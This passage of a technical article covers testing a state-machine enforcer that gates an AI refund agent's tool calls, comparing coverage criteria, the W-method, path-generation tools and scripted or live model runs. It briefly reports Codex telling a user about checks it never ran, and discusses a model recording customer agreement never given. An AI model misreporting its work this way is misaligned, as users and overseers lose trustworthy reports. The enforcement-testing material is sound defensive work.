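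"All transitions coverage" has two meanings. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, uses the term for all 25 cells of the table and uses "valid transitions coverage" for the eight permitted transitions. Rechtberger and colleagues use "All Transitions Coverage" to mean covering the edges of the drawn graph, and they leave tests of illegal transitions out of their comparison. A report of "100% transition coverage" for the refund agent could therefore mean that the tests tried 8 cells or 25. According to ISTQB, covering only the valid transitions is the most common practice, but tests of mission-critical and safety-critical software should at least try the invalid ones too. The same standard arguably suits an agent that pays out money.

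A refused call does not change the state, so a tester could add all 17 refusals to the eleven-action suite and cover the completed machine with two tests and 28 actions. ISTQB recommends only one invalid transition per test, because one defect can hide another. If an enforcer wrongly allows `refund` in Order open, it may move to a different state, and the later calls in that test would then not be checked in the states the tester intended.

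Under this advice, each test takes the shortest path to a state and then makes one forbidden call, which gives 17 tests with 43 actions. Adding the eleven-action suite brings the total to 19 tests and 54 actions, which is still trivial for ordinary code. However, a test that stops at the refusal doesn't check the state afterwards. Adding a permitted call at the end would help in 12 of the 17 tests. The other five make their forbidden call in Closed, where the machine permits nothing.

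### Generating paths with XState and GraphWalker

XState, a JavaScript library for building state machines, can generate test paths from them. According to *Graph & Paths*, the current guide from XState's developer, Stately, `getShortestPaths` returns a shortest path to each reachable state, and `getSimplePaths` uses a depth-first search to find all paths without cycles. The tester then supplies code to perform each event and check each state. For the refund agent, performing an event would mean submitting a tool call to the enforcer.

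The guide recommends simple paths for complete transition coverage, but they don't always provide it. For the refund agent, once the tester removes paths that are only the beginnings of others, three remain:

- `verify`, `close`
- `verify`, `look_up`, `close`
- `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`

They take five of the eight transitions. `refund` is missing again because it returns to Verified, and a path without cycles can't visit Verified twice. A refused call always returns to the state it came from, so for the same reason neither function will produce one, even if the tester enters the completed machine.

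An earlier version of the library handled this better. Stately's *Test paths*, the guide to that version, gives the example of a checkbox. One click visits both states and exercises the only event, but it doesn't show that a second click clears the box. The older test package therefore covered every transition by default. Stately's visual editor has offered transition coverage as an option since 2023 (Kalbag, *Generate test paths and create machines faster than ever before*, 2023).

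XState treats each combination of state and variable values as a separate state, so a machine that kept a running total of refunds could have infinitely many states. The tester then has to specify when the search should stop.

GraphWalker, another test-generation tool, combines a path generator, which is a rule for choosing the next transition, with a stop condition, such as a percentage of edges or a number of steps. GraphWalker's *Path Generators* describes the generators, and its *Stop Conditions* lists the conditions. Three of the generators are relevant here.

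- `random` chooses uniformly among the transitions available.
- `quick_random` picks something it hasn't visited yet, takes a shortest path there, and repeats.
- `new_york_street_sweeper` computes a postman tour.

The postman generator needs a graph in which every state is reachable from every other, so a tester would have to add the reset edge to the refund agent's graph by hand. It also ignores guards, the conditions on transitions, so it may produce a tour that the real system can't follow. AltWalker's *Path Generation* warns that a guard may also block the path `quick_random` has chosen.

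A random walk is a poor way to test the refund agent. If each permitted action is equally likely and a new case starts whenever one closes, only one case in six includes a refund. The average case has 3.8 actions, so the walk takes about 23 actions on average to complete its first case with a refund, whereas the postman suite covers all eight transitions in eleven actions.

Some tools also count the completed machine's transitions wrongly. The web application by Xu and colleagues identifies each edge only by its pair of nodes, without the action's name. It therefore merges all refusals in a state into one loop, which in Order open also includes the permitted `look_up`. The tool would count 12 edges where the completed machine has 25 transitions, and it could report full coverage after a test had tried only one forbidden call in each state.

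### Asking a language model for the suite

A language model can also write test paths from the graph. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models*, Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya (2026) gave five models the graphs of four systems and asked for test suites with full coverage. The systems were a traffic light controller, a RISC-V processor, a demonstration bank called Parabank, and a test management platform called Testinium. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five models, with GraphWalker's two random generators. GraphWalker covered every transition in each case.

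| System | Transitions | Steps, Claude Opus 4.5 (transitions covered) | Steps, `quick_random` | Steps, `random` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 18 | 89 (94.4%) | 107 | 2,809 |
| RISC-V | 36 | 105 (100%) | 114 | 532 |
| Parabank | 144 | 351 (100%) | 727 | 3,523 |
| Testinium | 259 | 657 (91.0%) | 1,149 | 20,799 |

On average, the model's suites took 300 steps and covered 96.3% of the transitions, while `quick_random` took 524 steps and `random` took 6,916. This comparison overstates the language model's advantage, though Sanli and colleagues see strong potential in the results. Two of the model's suites are shorter partly because they stop before covering every transition, and a random walk often needs the most steps to reach the last few. On Parabank, only 20.4% of the model's suite passed. When a suite contained a nonexistent transition, the checking software restarted from a known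 state and still credited the valid parts. Only the RISC-V comparison avoids both problems, and there the model saved nine steps out of 114.

The results also varied widely with the prompt and the model. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 100% of Parabank when prompted for a quick-random suite, but none of it when prompted for a random one. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered none of RISC-V with either prompt. Sanli and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures would require repeated runs. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But on a graph that meets the requirements of GraphWalker's postman generator, even a perfect language model could at best equal that generator, which covers every transition in the fewest possible steps. Sanli and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison.

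## What full coverage guarantees

A test suite can cover every transition of the refund agent's policy machine and still fail to detect an enforcer that pays refunds it should refuse. The criteria compared so far differ in how much they require tests to exercise. Rechtberger and colleagues caution that which defects those tests will find is a separate and more complex question. Answering it requires a list of the ways an enforcer can depart from its table.

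### Wrong answers and wrong states

Each cell of the table specifies an answer (allowed or refused) and a next state. An output fault is a wrong answer, such as allowing `refund` in Order open or refusing `close` in Verified. A transfer fault is a move to the wrong state after a right answer. For example, if the enforcer correctly allows `look_up` in Confirmed but then stays in Confirmed, the fault can't show until a later call. Chow drew this distinction in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978) and treated extra or missing states as a further class of error.

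A suite that tries every action in every state catches every output fault, provided there are no transfer faults. Peleska and Huang (2021) prove this in their lecture notes, *Test Automation*. Until its first wrong answer, an enforcer without transfer faults is always in the state that the table predicts, so trying each action once in each state is enough, whatever route the test takes to that state. Chow checked one design by hand, a graphics command language, and found four output faults and four transfer faults. Every transfer fault came with a wrong answer, so covering each transition once would have revealed all the faults.

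Weaker suites guarantee less. A suite that tests only the eight permitted transitions can't detect actions that the enforcer wrongly permits, and one that tests only the 17 refused cells can't detect wrong refusals. An enforcer that refuses every refund passes both shortest-path tests.

Whether a suite catches a transfer fault depends on which calls its tests make after the faulty transition. For example, an enforcer that stays in Confirmed after `look_up` will refuse `confirm` and `close`, which the table allows in Order open. Both eleven-action suites from the previous section catch this fault because each goes on to make one of these calls. A test that stopped right after `look_up` would miss it.

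### A confirmation that carries over

A slightly different fault is much harder to catch. Suppose the programmer stores the table's current row in one variable and the customer's agreement in a separate yes/no flag, and `refund` checks only the flag. `confirm` sets the flag, while `refund` and `close` clear it. `look_up` should clear it too, but the programmer forgot to include that step.

After `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, this enforcer is in a sixth state that isn't in the table. It allows the same calls as in Order open, plus `refund`.

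The enforcer passes every all-transitions suite for the policy machine, and every suite of transition pairs, prime paths or longer permitted sequences. These suites miss the fault because the sixth state responds correctly to every call that the table permits in Order open, so only a forbidden call can expose it.

The 17 refusal tests attempt forbidden calls, including `refund` in Order open. If each test takes the shortest path to its state, the test for this call is `verify`, `look_up`, `refund`. The flag is unset because nobody has confirmed anything, so the enforcer correctly refuses. The suite of 19 tests and 54 actions from the previous section therefore passes despite the fault, even though it covers all 25 transitions of the completed machine. The 28-action suite might catch the fault by luck. Its longer test visits Order open three times, and the attempted refund exposes the fault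 only if it comes on the third visit, which follows a confirmation.

The shortest test that exposes the fault is `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `refund`. Pair coverage of the completed machine guarantees a test that makes the last two calls starting from Confirmed, because one of the 125 pairs is `look_up` from Confirmed followed by a refused `refund`. The enforcer will wrongly allow the refund whatever route the test takes to Confirmed.

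Pair coverage is still not a safe criterion in general. If the confirmation carried over only from the second `look_up` onwards, a suite could cover the pair `look_up`, `refund` with the test `verify`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `refund` and miss the fault. Chow shows with a small example that pair coverage can miss transfer faults even if the implementation has no extra states. Tests may reach the same transition by different routes, and after a transfer fault these routes can end in different states, so that each state is only partly checked.

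Chow's remedy is to fix one route to each transition and try every possible next action after that same route. This catches every output and transfer fault in an enforcer with no more states than the table, as long as a single action can tell any two of the table's states apart. The refund agent meets this condition.

### The W-method

The W-method generalises this idea to machines whose states are harder to tell apart and to implementations with extra states. Chow published it in 1978, and Vasilevskii independently reached the same result in 1973. For the refund agent, assuming no extra states, the steps are as follows.

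1. Build a state cover, a set with one sequence leading to each state. The five shortest paths will do, including the empty one for Start.
2. Build a transition cover by adding each of the five actions to the end of each path. Together with the empty sequence, this gives 26 sequences.
3. Find a characterization set, a set of sequences such that any two states respond differently to at least one of them. The four single actions `verify`, `confirm`, `refund` and `close` are enough. Only Start allows `verify`, only Order open allows `confirm`, and only Confirmed allows `refund`. Of the two states left, Verified allows `close` and Closed does not.
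4. Add each member of the characterization set to the end of each sequence in the transition cover.

This gives 26 × 4 = 104 sequences. Removing those that are only the beginnings of others leaves a suite of 84 tests and 312 actions.

The proof has two parts. Suppose that an enforcer with at most five states passes the suite, which includes each shortest path followed by each of the four identifying actions. The set of answers to these actions is different after each of the five paths, so the paths must end in five different states. The enforcer has no other states, and each of the five matches exactly one row of the table.

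The second part tests the transitions. For every cell in the table, the suite takes the shortest path to the cell's state, performs the cell's action, and then tries the four identifying actions. This checks the enforcer's answer and shows which state it has moved to. If every result matches the table, the enforcer has the same states and transitions as the table, though the states may have different names, and it will give the same answers as the table to sequences of any length.

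If an enforcer has extra states, the shortest paths may miss some of them. But while any reachable state remains unreached, one more action from some state already reached leads to a new one. If the table has n states and the enforcer has at most m, then m − n further actions are enough to reach every reachable state. The general suite therefore inserts every possible sequence of up to m − n actions between the transition cover and the characterization set.

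The theorem says that an enforcer passes this suite if and only if it gives the same answers as the table to every sequence of actions. It has four assumptions:

- The table is deterministic, complete and minimal: each action in each state has exactly one answer and one next state, and no two states respond alike to every sequence.
- The enforcer is also deterministic and complete, and takes the same actions.
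- The tester can reliably reset the enforcer to its starting state before each test.
- The enforcer has at most m states, where states that behave alike count as one, and the tester knows m.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) stresses that a pass determines the answers to infinitely many sequences, and that for m = n the suite is only polynomial in size. The bound on states is essential because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), an implementation can behave correctly for as many steps as the longest test and go wrong on the next one. If the longest test has 1,000 calls, the suite can't rule out an enforcer that counts calls and allows everything after the thousandth.

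When the bound is wrong, as it is for the carry-over fault, detection can depend on which characterization set the suite uses. The suite of 104 sequences catches the fault because it includes `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `refund`. But `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm` and `close` also form a valid characterization set, which identifies Confirmed as the only state that allows `look_up` but not `close`. The suite built from this set also has 104 sequences, but it misses the fault. After `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, it tries each of the four actions in the set, gets the results expected in Order open, and never tries `refund`.

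Both suites are designed for an enforcer with at most five states, and this one has six, so the theorem doesn't apply to either. The first suite catches the fault only because its identifying actions happen to reveal it. Allowing for one extra state guarantees that the fault is caught with either set of identifying actions, because the suite then includes every pair of actions after each shortest path, including `look_up` then `refund` after the path to Confirmed. This takes at most 26 × 24 = 624 sequences, of which 524 are distinct and 420 remain after the tester drops those that are only the beginnings of others.

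| Suite for the refund agent | Certain to catch | Provided that the enforcer has | Carry-over fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-states or shortest-path | No whole class of fault | – | Missed |
| 8 permitted transitions | Every wrong refusal | No transfer faults | Missed |
| All 25 transitions | Every output fault | No transfer faults | Missed if tests take shortest paths |
| All 125 pairs | Every output fault | No transfer faults | Caught |
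| All 125 pairs, with one fixed route to each transition | Every fault | At most 5 states | Caught |
| W-method, m = 5 | Every fault | At most 5 states | Depends on the characterization set |
| W-method, m = 6 | Every fault | At most 6 states | Caught |

### The cost of extra states

Let P be the transition cover, W the characterization set and X the set of actions, with bars for the number of members in each. The number of sequences is at most

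|P| · |W| · (1 + |X| + |X|² + … + |X|^(m−n)).

Peleska and Huang give the growth of the W-method's test suite as n² · |X|^(m−n+1), which is polynomial when m = n. They also prove that trying every sequence of m + n − 1 actions would be enough, but for a five-state enforcer that means 5⁹ = 1,953,125 tests, while the W-method needs 84. Each extra state still multiplies the size of the W-method's suite by roughly the number of actions.

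For the refund agent, the formula simplifies to 26 × (5^(m−4) − 1), which gives 104 sequences for five states, 624 for six and 3,224 for seven. Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume only a few extra states, since one more yes/no variable can double the number of states. For the refund agent, one such variable raises the bound from five states to ten, which means up to 406,224 sequences. A second raises the bound to 20 states and the maximum to about four trillion sequences.

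They keep the same tests but assume instead that every state of the implementation lies within k actions of a state that the state cover reaches. They prove that a W-method suite built for k extra states catches every fault in any such implementation, however many states it has. With k = 1, the refund agent's 524 distinct sequences cover enforcers with up to 26 states. The faulty enforcer's sixth state is one `look_up` beyond the shortest path to Confirmed, so the guarantee covers this enforcer. A forgotten flag will often be this easy to reach, because the fault takes effect on the action that should have changed the flag. The guarantee would not cover an enforcer that carried the confirmation over only from the third `look_up` onwards, and the suite would miss that fault.

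### Smaller suites and single properties

Later methods mostly reduce the number of tests in the identifying step. The Wp-method, from *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991), uses the whole characterization set to confirm that the expected states exist. It then checks where each remaining transition leads, using only the sequences needed to recognise the expected state. For example, `confirm` alone is enough to recognise Order open. For the refund agent with m = 5, this reduces the suite from 84 tests to 37. However, the smaller suite misses the fault that the larger one caught by luck, because it tries only `confirm` after `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`. With m = 6, the Wp-method is certain to catch the fault.

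A characterization set can also consist of a single longer sequence. The refund agent's five states each respond differently to the sequence `refund`, `confirm`, `close`, `verify`, and the resulting suite of 26 tests and 169 actions catches the carry-over fault. The sequence `confirm`, `refund`, `close`, `verify` also distinguishes the states, but a suite built from it misses the fault because the new confirmation makes the refund legitimate. When more than one sequence would work, it seems sensible to put the dangerous action first.

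The H-method makes test suites smaller still by choosing identifying sequences separately for each pair of states it must tell apart. Peleska and Huang show that the W-method's theorem follows from the H-method's, and report that the H-method's suites are significantly smaller. However, Vaandrager and Melse's wider guarantee, which holds for the W-method and the Wp-method, does not always hold for the H-method or two related methods. Their example is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. For this turnstile, SPYH, one of the related methods, produces five tests that catch every fault in implementations with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, even though each of its extra states is only one action away from a state that the state cover reaches. The sequence coin, push, coin, push would have exposed the fault.

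A company may care less about full agreement with the table than about one rule, such as issuing no refund without a current confirmation. In *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2021) write such a rule as a list of requirements, each with a state, an input and the acceptable outputs. For the refund rule, the only acceptable output for `refund` in the states Start, Verified, Order open and Closed is "refused". Passing the test suite guarantees that the rule holds, under the same kind of bound on the number of states, but the suite may miss faults unrelated to the rule.

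The main example, a controller for the seat-belt and return-to-seat signs in an aircraft cabin, has 24 states and nine inputs. The table gives the number of tests needed to establish full agreement by the H-method, and the number needed to establish only that a loss of cabin pressure always switches the seat-belt signs on and the return-to-seat signs off.

| Extra states allowed | Full agreement | Cabin-pressure rule only |
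|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 | 193 |
| 1 | 4,069 | 1,737 |
| 2 | 35,325 | 15,633 |

The single rule needs 56–63% fewer tests, but its suite still grows ninefold with each extra state. A broader rule, which covered all the safety-related outputs and manual activation of the signs, needed only 23–35% fewer. A failed test doesn't prove that the enforcer broke the rule, because a test also fails if it exposes any other departure from the table. Huang and Peleska describe a second kind of suite that fails only if the enforcer breaks the rule, but it usually needs more tests, such as 16 instead of four in a three-state example. They recommend the first kind for practical use.

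Other work deals with machines whose transitions also depend on data. Krafczyk's *Complete property-oriented testing* adapts the testing of single properties to such machines. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) groups the inputs into classes and uses only one input from each class in the W-method's search for extra states, the part that grows exponentially. It keeps the full set of inputs for checking individual transitions.

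### Whether an enforcer meets the assumptions

An enforcer whose decisions depend only on the calls so far is deterministic. In practice, an enforcer may also read a clock or a database, for example to check whether the refund period has expired, and two parallel calls may arrive in either order. The tester can control for this by fixing the time and data and submitting one call at a time.

The completed table has an entry for all 25 state-action combinations, so it meets the completeness requirement. It is also minimal because the characterization set distinguishes all five states.

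The requirement that the table and the enforcer take the same actions is less straightforward, because the table's five actions leave out the arguments. In the sequence that exposes the carry-over fault, the second `look_up` must open a different order from the first. If it reopened the same order, the customer would at least have agreed to that refund. Tests of an enforcer that compares order numbers need at least two versions of `look_up`, one for each of two orders, and a larger table to match. Chow's method assumes that no variables or counters influence the order of actions. If there are only a few, with small ranges, a tester can remove them by making each combination of their values a separate state.

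Reset is usually easy, since each test can open a new case. But if the enforcer stores its state under the customer's name, a second test with the same customer might start in the Verified state. Using a new customer for every test avoids this.

Knowing m is the hardest part. Chow leaves the estimate to human judgement, usually based on the design. For an enforcer, the tester can read the code and count what it stores. If it keeps a single variable with five possible values, m is 5 and 84 tests are enough. The faulty enforcer keeps such a variable and one flag, which makes ten combinations, although only six can occur. A tester who didn't know that would have to set m to 10 and run up to 406,224 sequences of at most ten actions each. That is at most about four million calls, which ordinary code running in memory can handle. With a second flag this would no longer be practical, and the tester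 would have to rely on Vaandrager and Melse's assumption that any wrong state is close to a shortest path.

The state count must also include everything that affects the enforcer's answers. A cache or a retry counter adds states just as a flag does, and either may be in a library the tester hasn't read.

### Whether a live model meets them

A live model violates most of these theorems' assumptions, including determinism, which it lacks in ordinary use. Versions of the theorems for nondeterministic systems assume that running a test some number of times, c, reveals every possible reaction. Peleska and Huang call this the complete testing assumption. In practice, testers choose c by watching which code and states the runs have covered. That coverage doesn't show that a language model has produced every possible reply, and a rare reply may not appear in any fixed number of runs. Repeated runs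 can still support a statistical estimate.

The W-method also requires the tester to choose the actions, such as submitting `look_up` and then `refund` to see what happens. With a live model, the tester controls only the customer's messages and the tool results, and the model decides whether to attempt the refund. The model's inputs are text, so there is no short list of them to try in every state.

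The number of states has no usable bound, because a model's next call can depend on everything in the conversation so far. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware limits make every system finite in principle, but that the limit is far too large for any practical test of equivalence. Reset is the only requirement that is fairly simple to meet. Starting a new conversation resets the agent, unless it keeps a memory between conversations or the provider changes the model between tests.

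But the theorem doesn't have to apply to the model to rule out forbidden calls. An enforcer that agrees with the table on every sequence also agrees on any sequence the model produces, however unpredictable, as long as every call passes through the enforcer.

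## Testing the enforcer with scripted model replies

The rest of the agent's software is responsible for passing every call to the enforcer and obeying its answers. To check that it does, a tester can run the complete agent with the model replaced by a stand-in that returns prewritten replies in order. The software sends its requests as usual and handles each reply as if a model had produced it.

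In such a scripted run, the tester chooses every call, and the same script gives the same result each time. The coverage criteria, and even the W-method's guarantee, therefore apply to the enforcer and the code around it together, provided the tester counts the states of both. Scripted runs are also fast. Phoenix's *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real* describes a slideshow-making agent for which a live test took 90 seconds and a scripted one takes a few tens of milliseconds. At those speeds, the 84 tests of the refund agent's W-method suite would take a few seconds instead of two hours.

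### One scripted run

Suppose a customer agrees to a refund on order A, and the agent then opens order B and tries to pay. The script contains the calls `verify`, `look_up` (A), `confirm`, `look_up` (B), `refund`, `confirm`, `refund` and `close`, followed by a text reply that ends the loop. The fourth call goes through these steps:

1. The stand-in returns a reply that calls `look_up` with the number of order B.
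2. The software extracts the call and passes it to the enforcer, which is in Confirmed and allows it.
3. A stub, which replaces the real tool, logs the call and returns a prepared record of order B.
4. The enforcer moves to Order open, and the software adds the record to its next request.
5. The test compares the enforcer's answer, the new state and the stub's log with the expected values, and fails if any of them differ.

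The next reply contains a proposed call to `refund`. The enforcer should refuse it and stay in Order open, and the `refund` stub should log nothing. The remaining calls finish the case properly, so the final log should contain exactly one payment, for order B. An enforcer with the carry-over fault fails this test at the fifth call.

The stub's log matters because a check can give the right answer after the tool has already run. Stately's *Migrating from a hand-rolled loop* starts with a support agent that needs a person's approval for each email. The function that calls the model also runs whatever tools the model chose, so the email is sent before the agent asks for approval. A test that only checked whether the agent asked would still pass.

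Phoenix recommends stubbing as little as possible, because a test with every tool stubbed still passes when a real tool breaks. His tests run the real tools on shared test data. He stubs a tool's output only if running the tool would be slow or expensive, or would have outside effects. His software checks each prepared output against the tool's declared format. For the refund agent, `refund` needs a stub, but `look_up` could read a test database.

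Scripted calls should also try every route to the same effect. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found that 152 offered several routes to similar powers, such as a file tool and a shell command. Of those 152, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but a control on one route may not cover another. If the refund agent could also run shell commands, a suite limited to its five tools wouldn't show whether a command could reach the payments system.

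### Replies outside the table

The refund table has five actions, but a model can return a misspelt tool name, several calls at once or no call. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that appear only when code mishandles a particular model reply. They found 255 among 3,037 much-discussed issue reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI.

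In one LangChain report, the model answered in plain text where the code expected a structured reply, which raised an error. In a Gemini CLI report, the number of tool results didn't match the number of tool calls, and the provider rejected every further request. The refund agent could hit the same problem if the model proposed two calls at once, the enforcer refused one, and the software returned a result only for the other. A stand-in for the provider that accepts any request would hide this problem, so the stand-in should reject whatever the real provider would reject.

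In 108 of the 255 cases, there was no error message. Codex gave one user a detailed account of checks it had supposedly carried out, but the log contained no such tool calls. For the refund agent, a tester could script a final reply that promises the customer a refund when none has taken place. The test shows whether the software catches this, though whether it should is a design decision.

Stately's *Decisions* describes a library for building agents in which the model picks an event, much like a tool call here. The library checks that the event is among those on offer, that its arguments have the right form, and that the machine accepts it in its current state. A tester could script one bad reply to fail each check. For the refund agent, these could be a call to a nonexistent tool, a `refund` without an order number, and a `refund` in Order open. By default, the library prompts the model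 again after a bad choice and gives up after three attempts. The retry counter adds states, so the tester should also script three bad replies in a row.

The library can reserve an event for people, so the model never gets it as an option. Reserving `confirm` this way would prevent a model from recording an agreement the customer never gave.

### Searching every branch

A script follows one path, but Stately's *Testing and verification* documents functions that search many paths, again without calling a model. The library's version 2.0 was still in alpha in late 2026, so details may change. An agent built with the library runs directly on its state machine, and the tests use the same transitions and guards as a live run. For an agent with a separate enforcer, the same search would check only the policy machine.

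`simulateAgent` plays a single script. `explorePaths` tries every event the machine accepts wherever the model has a choice, and every acceptable answer wherever the machine waits for a person. It counts the choices a guard rejects but doesn't follow them, so what happens after a refusal needs separate tests.

The tester scripts the tools' outputs and any text the model would write. If a tool has several possible outputs, each gets its own branch. Failures need entries too, because without them the search never enters states that the machine reaches only when, say, the payments system is down. If a tool has neither an output nor a failure listed, the branch stops there and the report names the tool.

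By default, a path can contain at most eight branch points, the report can contain at most 200 finished paths, and the search expands at most 100,000 branch points. A separate budget, 250,000 branch points by default, covers the whole call, including searches of any smaller machines inside the main one. The tester can also add a time limit.

The refund agent reaches these limits quickly. If each permitted call counts as one branch point and the search ignores arguments, a depth limit of eight calls gives 81 paths. The agent closes the case in 37 of them, and the limit cuts off the other 44. Raising the limit to ten calls gives 274 paths, more than the report can hold. When a limit stops the search, the report sets `partial` to true. It sets `complete` to true only if the search covered every path, and otherwise lists the gaps under `unexplored`.

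### When "not reachable" is a proof

`canReach` uses the same kind of search to check whether the machine can ever reach a given situation. If it can, the function returns a shortest sequence of events that leads there, which anyone can replay. The search may stop before it finds a reachable situation, so according to Stately, `reachable: false` is a proof only if `complete` is true.

Searches are often incomplete because of missing arguments. By default, the search tries each event without arguments. A guard that allows refunds up to 100 rejects a refund with no amount, so the search never explores the payment. The library can fill in arguments that have a short list of possible values, such as yes or no. It can't do this for amounts or order numbers, so it marks the search as incomplete until the tester supplies values.

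Even then, the proof covers only the supplied values. Suppose the refund agent runs on Stately's library with the carry-over fault, and a tester asks whether it can refund an order that the customer hasn't agreed to. If the tester lists orders A and B, `canReach` finds the sequence `verify`, `look_up` (A), `confirm`, `look_up` (B), `refund`. If the tester lists only order A, every refund is for the order the customer agreed to, so the search can finish with `reachable: false` and `complete: true`. This is a correct proof for customers who have only one order.

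Stately's refund example uses the amounts 0, 1, 100, 100.01 and 500, and combines them with an order search that succeeds, finds nothing or fails. Stately advises testing each guard's threshold on both sides, since values between two thresholds take the same branch. This works if the tester has found all the thresholds.

The refund agent can also keep opening orders forever, so a search that treats every path as new will always hit the depth limit and prove only that no path up to that length reaches the target. For a full proof, the tester can supply a function, `dedupeBy`, that reduces each situation to a key. The search then explores a key again only if it finds a shorter path to it.

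The key must include everything that affects the machine's later behaviour. With the carry-over fault, a key that contains only the table's current row would be too coarse. The search first reaches Order open with no agreement recorded, and `refund` isn't available. When the search returns to Order open after a `confirm`, the key is the same, so it never tries `refund` with the leftover agreement. It could miss the fault and still be reported as complete.

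By default, outside events arrive only while the machine is waiting for them. Even a complete search therefore doesn't cover a customer who withdraws while the refund is in progress, unless the tester turns on a setting that lets events arrive during other work.

The email agent from Stately's migration guide is a larger example. In each round, the model can reply, continue or propose an email, which a person approves or rejects. A reply or a rejection ends the run, and continuing or sending an approved email leads to another round. With at most eight rounds, 510 paths end in a reply or a rejection and 256 use all eight rounds. `canReach` explores all 766 paths and finds none in which the machine sends an email while its `approved` flag is false.

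The printed test has two weaknesses. First, it checks only that `reachable` is false, so if someone later allowed more rounds without raising the search limits, an incomplete search would still pass. Checking `complete` as well would be safer. Second, only an approval changes the flag, so it stays true after the first approved email, and the test would still pass if a later version skipped approval for the second email.

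### How much of this code real test suites cover

Popular agents have uneven tests for the code that handles model replies. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 GitHub stars and a runnable test suite. From every place where an agent calls a model, they traced which lines and branches in the surrounding software depended directly or indirectly on the model's output. This code made up 22% of the lines on average, but 32% of the branches.

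The existing tests ran an average of 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches. Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in the code, and the tests detected 34% of them. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

To find out what the tests missed, they drew a random sample of 700 conditions (such as the expression an if-statement checks) from this code. Two annotators classified each condition by its purpose. The tests exercised every outcome of 26% of the conditions, some outcomes of 25%, and no outcomes of 50%.

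| Purpose of the condition | Conditions in the sample | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool actions | 165 | 38% |
| Handling feedback from tools and the environment | 87 | 18% |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 18% |
| Orchestration control | 98 | 14% |

Tool actions have explicit formats, so a tester can easily write valid ones and vary them. But orchestration conditions often depend on earlier steps and accumulated state, which a test has to reproduce first. A fault like the carried-over confirmation would also be in these conditions.

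In a separate classification, conditions that apply a policy had the highest share with every outcome tested, at 15 of 30. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these conditions did best because tests can replace the policy check with one that always returns "allow" or "refuse". Such a test shows that the software obeys a refusal, but not that the policy check refuses the right calls.

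Branch coverage is also much weaker than transition coverage for an enforcer that looks up each call in a table. The code may contain a single condition, which checks whether the call is allowed. One permitted call and one refused call then cover both branches but only 2 of the refund agent's 25 transitions.

Kimi Code's tests use scripted models, ready-made replies for different situations and simulated tool environments. OpenClaw's tests also replace the model, but each improvises its own set-up, and together they cover 57% of the relevant lines. A comparison of two projects can't show that the set-ups explain the difference in coverage, but an experiment by Xiong and colleagues supports the idea that realistic set-ups matter. Their tool, HarnessTester, has a language model write tests and tells the model which data formats, earlier steps and interactions the agent's code requires. Even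 when given the locations of 250 past bugs, HarnessTester detected only 43 (17%). It detected 15 without the information about the code's requirements, and existing test generators detected two.

### What a real model will try

A scripted run can't show whether a real model would ever make the scripted calls, or how often it would call `confirm` without asking the customer. Phoenix measures real model behavior separately, with live runs on a fixed set of tasks. The stand-in also returns the same replies whatever its input, so if a developer deleted the instruction to ask the customer first, tests of the permitted order would still pass.

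In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and other engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services combine scripted and real model replies in one conversation. They record what an agent does in response to each user message as a trace, with an entry for each significant operation, such as a tool call. Their tests make assertions about the trace, so the exact wording of the agent's answer doesn't matter, and a tester can reuse a test in German or Chinese by translating only the user's messages.

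One of their two case studies is an assistant for drivers. In a test about winter tyres, scripted replies take the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check. The driver then asks for an appointment, and a real model takes over. The test passes if the trace includes a search for available appointments and a booking with the right details. As written, it doesn't check the order of those two calls or rule out a second booking. The other case study, an agent that investigates cloud failures, includes a test of order. The agent must look up the system's architecture before reading logs, because different services produce similar error messages.

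The driver assistant's tests reached 96% combined statement and branch coverage on a small codebase of 136 statements. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis and tests that are easier to maintain, but they didn't compare development with and without the method and acknowledge that their evidence is only qualitative. The same approach could test the refund agent by scripting a shortest path to Confirmed and then letting a real model choose the next call. The test would reach Confirmed every time, but its result could still vary between runs.

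## Steering a live model through a declared workflow

Scripting the first few calls puts a live model in the state the tester wants, but it doesn't show whether a real conversation would ever lead there. In a fully live run, the tester controls only the customer's messages and the tool results. A coverage criterion still produces paths, such as `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `close`, and the tester has to turn each one into a situation where the model is likely to make those calls in that order.

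The first three calls need only a customer who gives their details, asks for a refund on order A and agrees to it. The fourth is harder because the model will probably call `refund` straight after `confirm`, before the customer can say anything else. Having `confirm` return a note that order B has replaced order A can prompt the model to open order B. The customer can then decide to leave, and the model should close the case. But the model may still refund order A, which takes the run off the path.

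### Testing as a game

*Tester versus Bug* (2018) treats testing as a two-player game in which the tester picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Coverage Games for Testing Nondeterministic Systems*, ask how many states the tester can be sure of visiting, whatever the system does. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. For the refund agent, the number is easy to find but useless. The tester can guarantee only one state out of five, because a model that only ever writes text never leaves Start.

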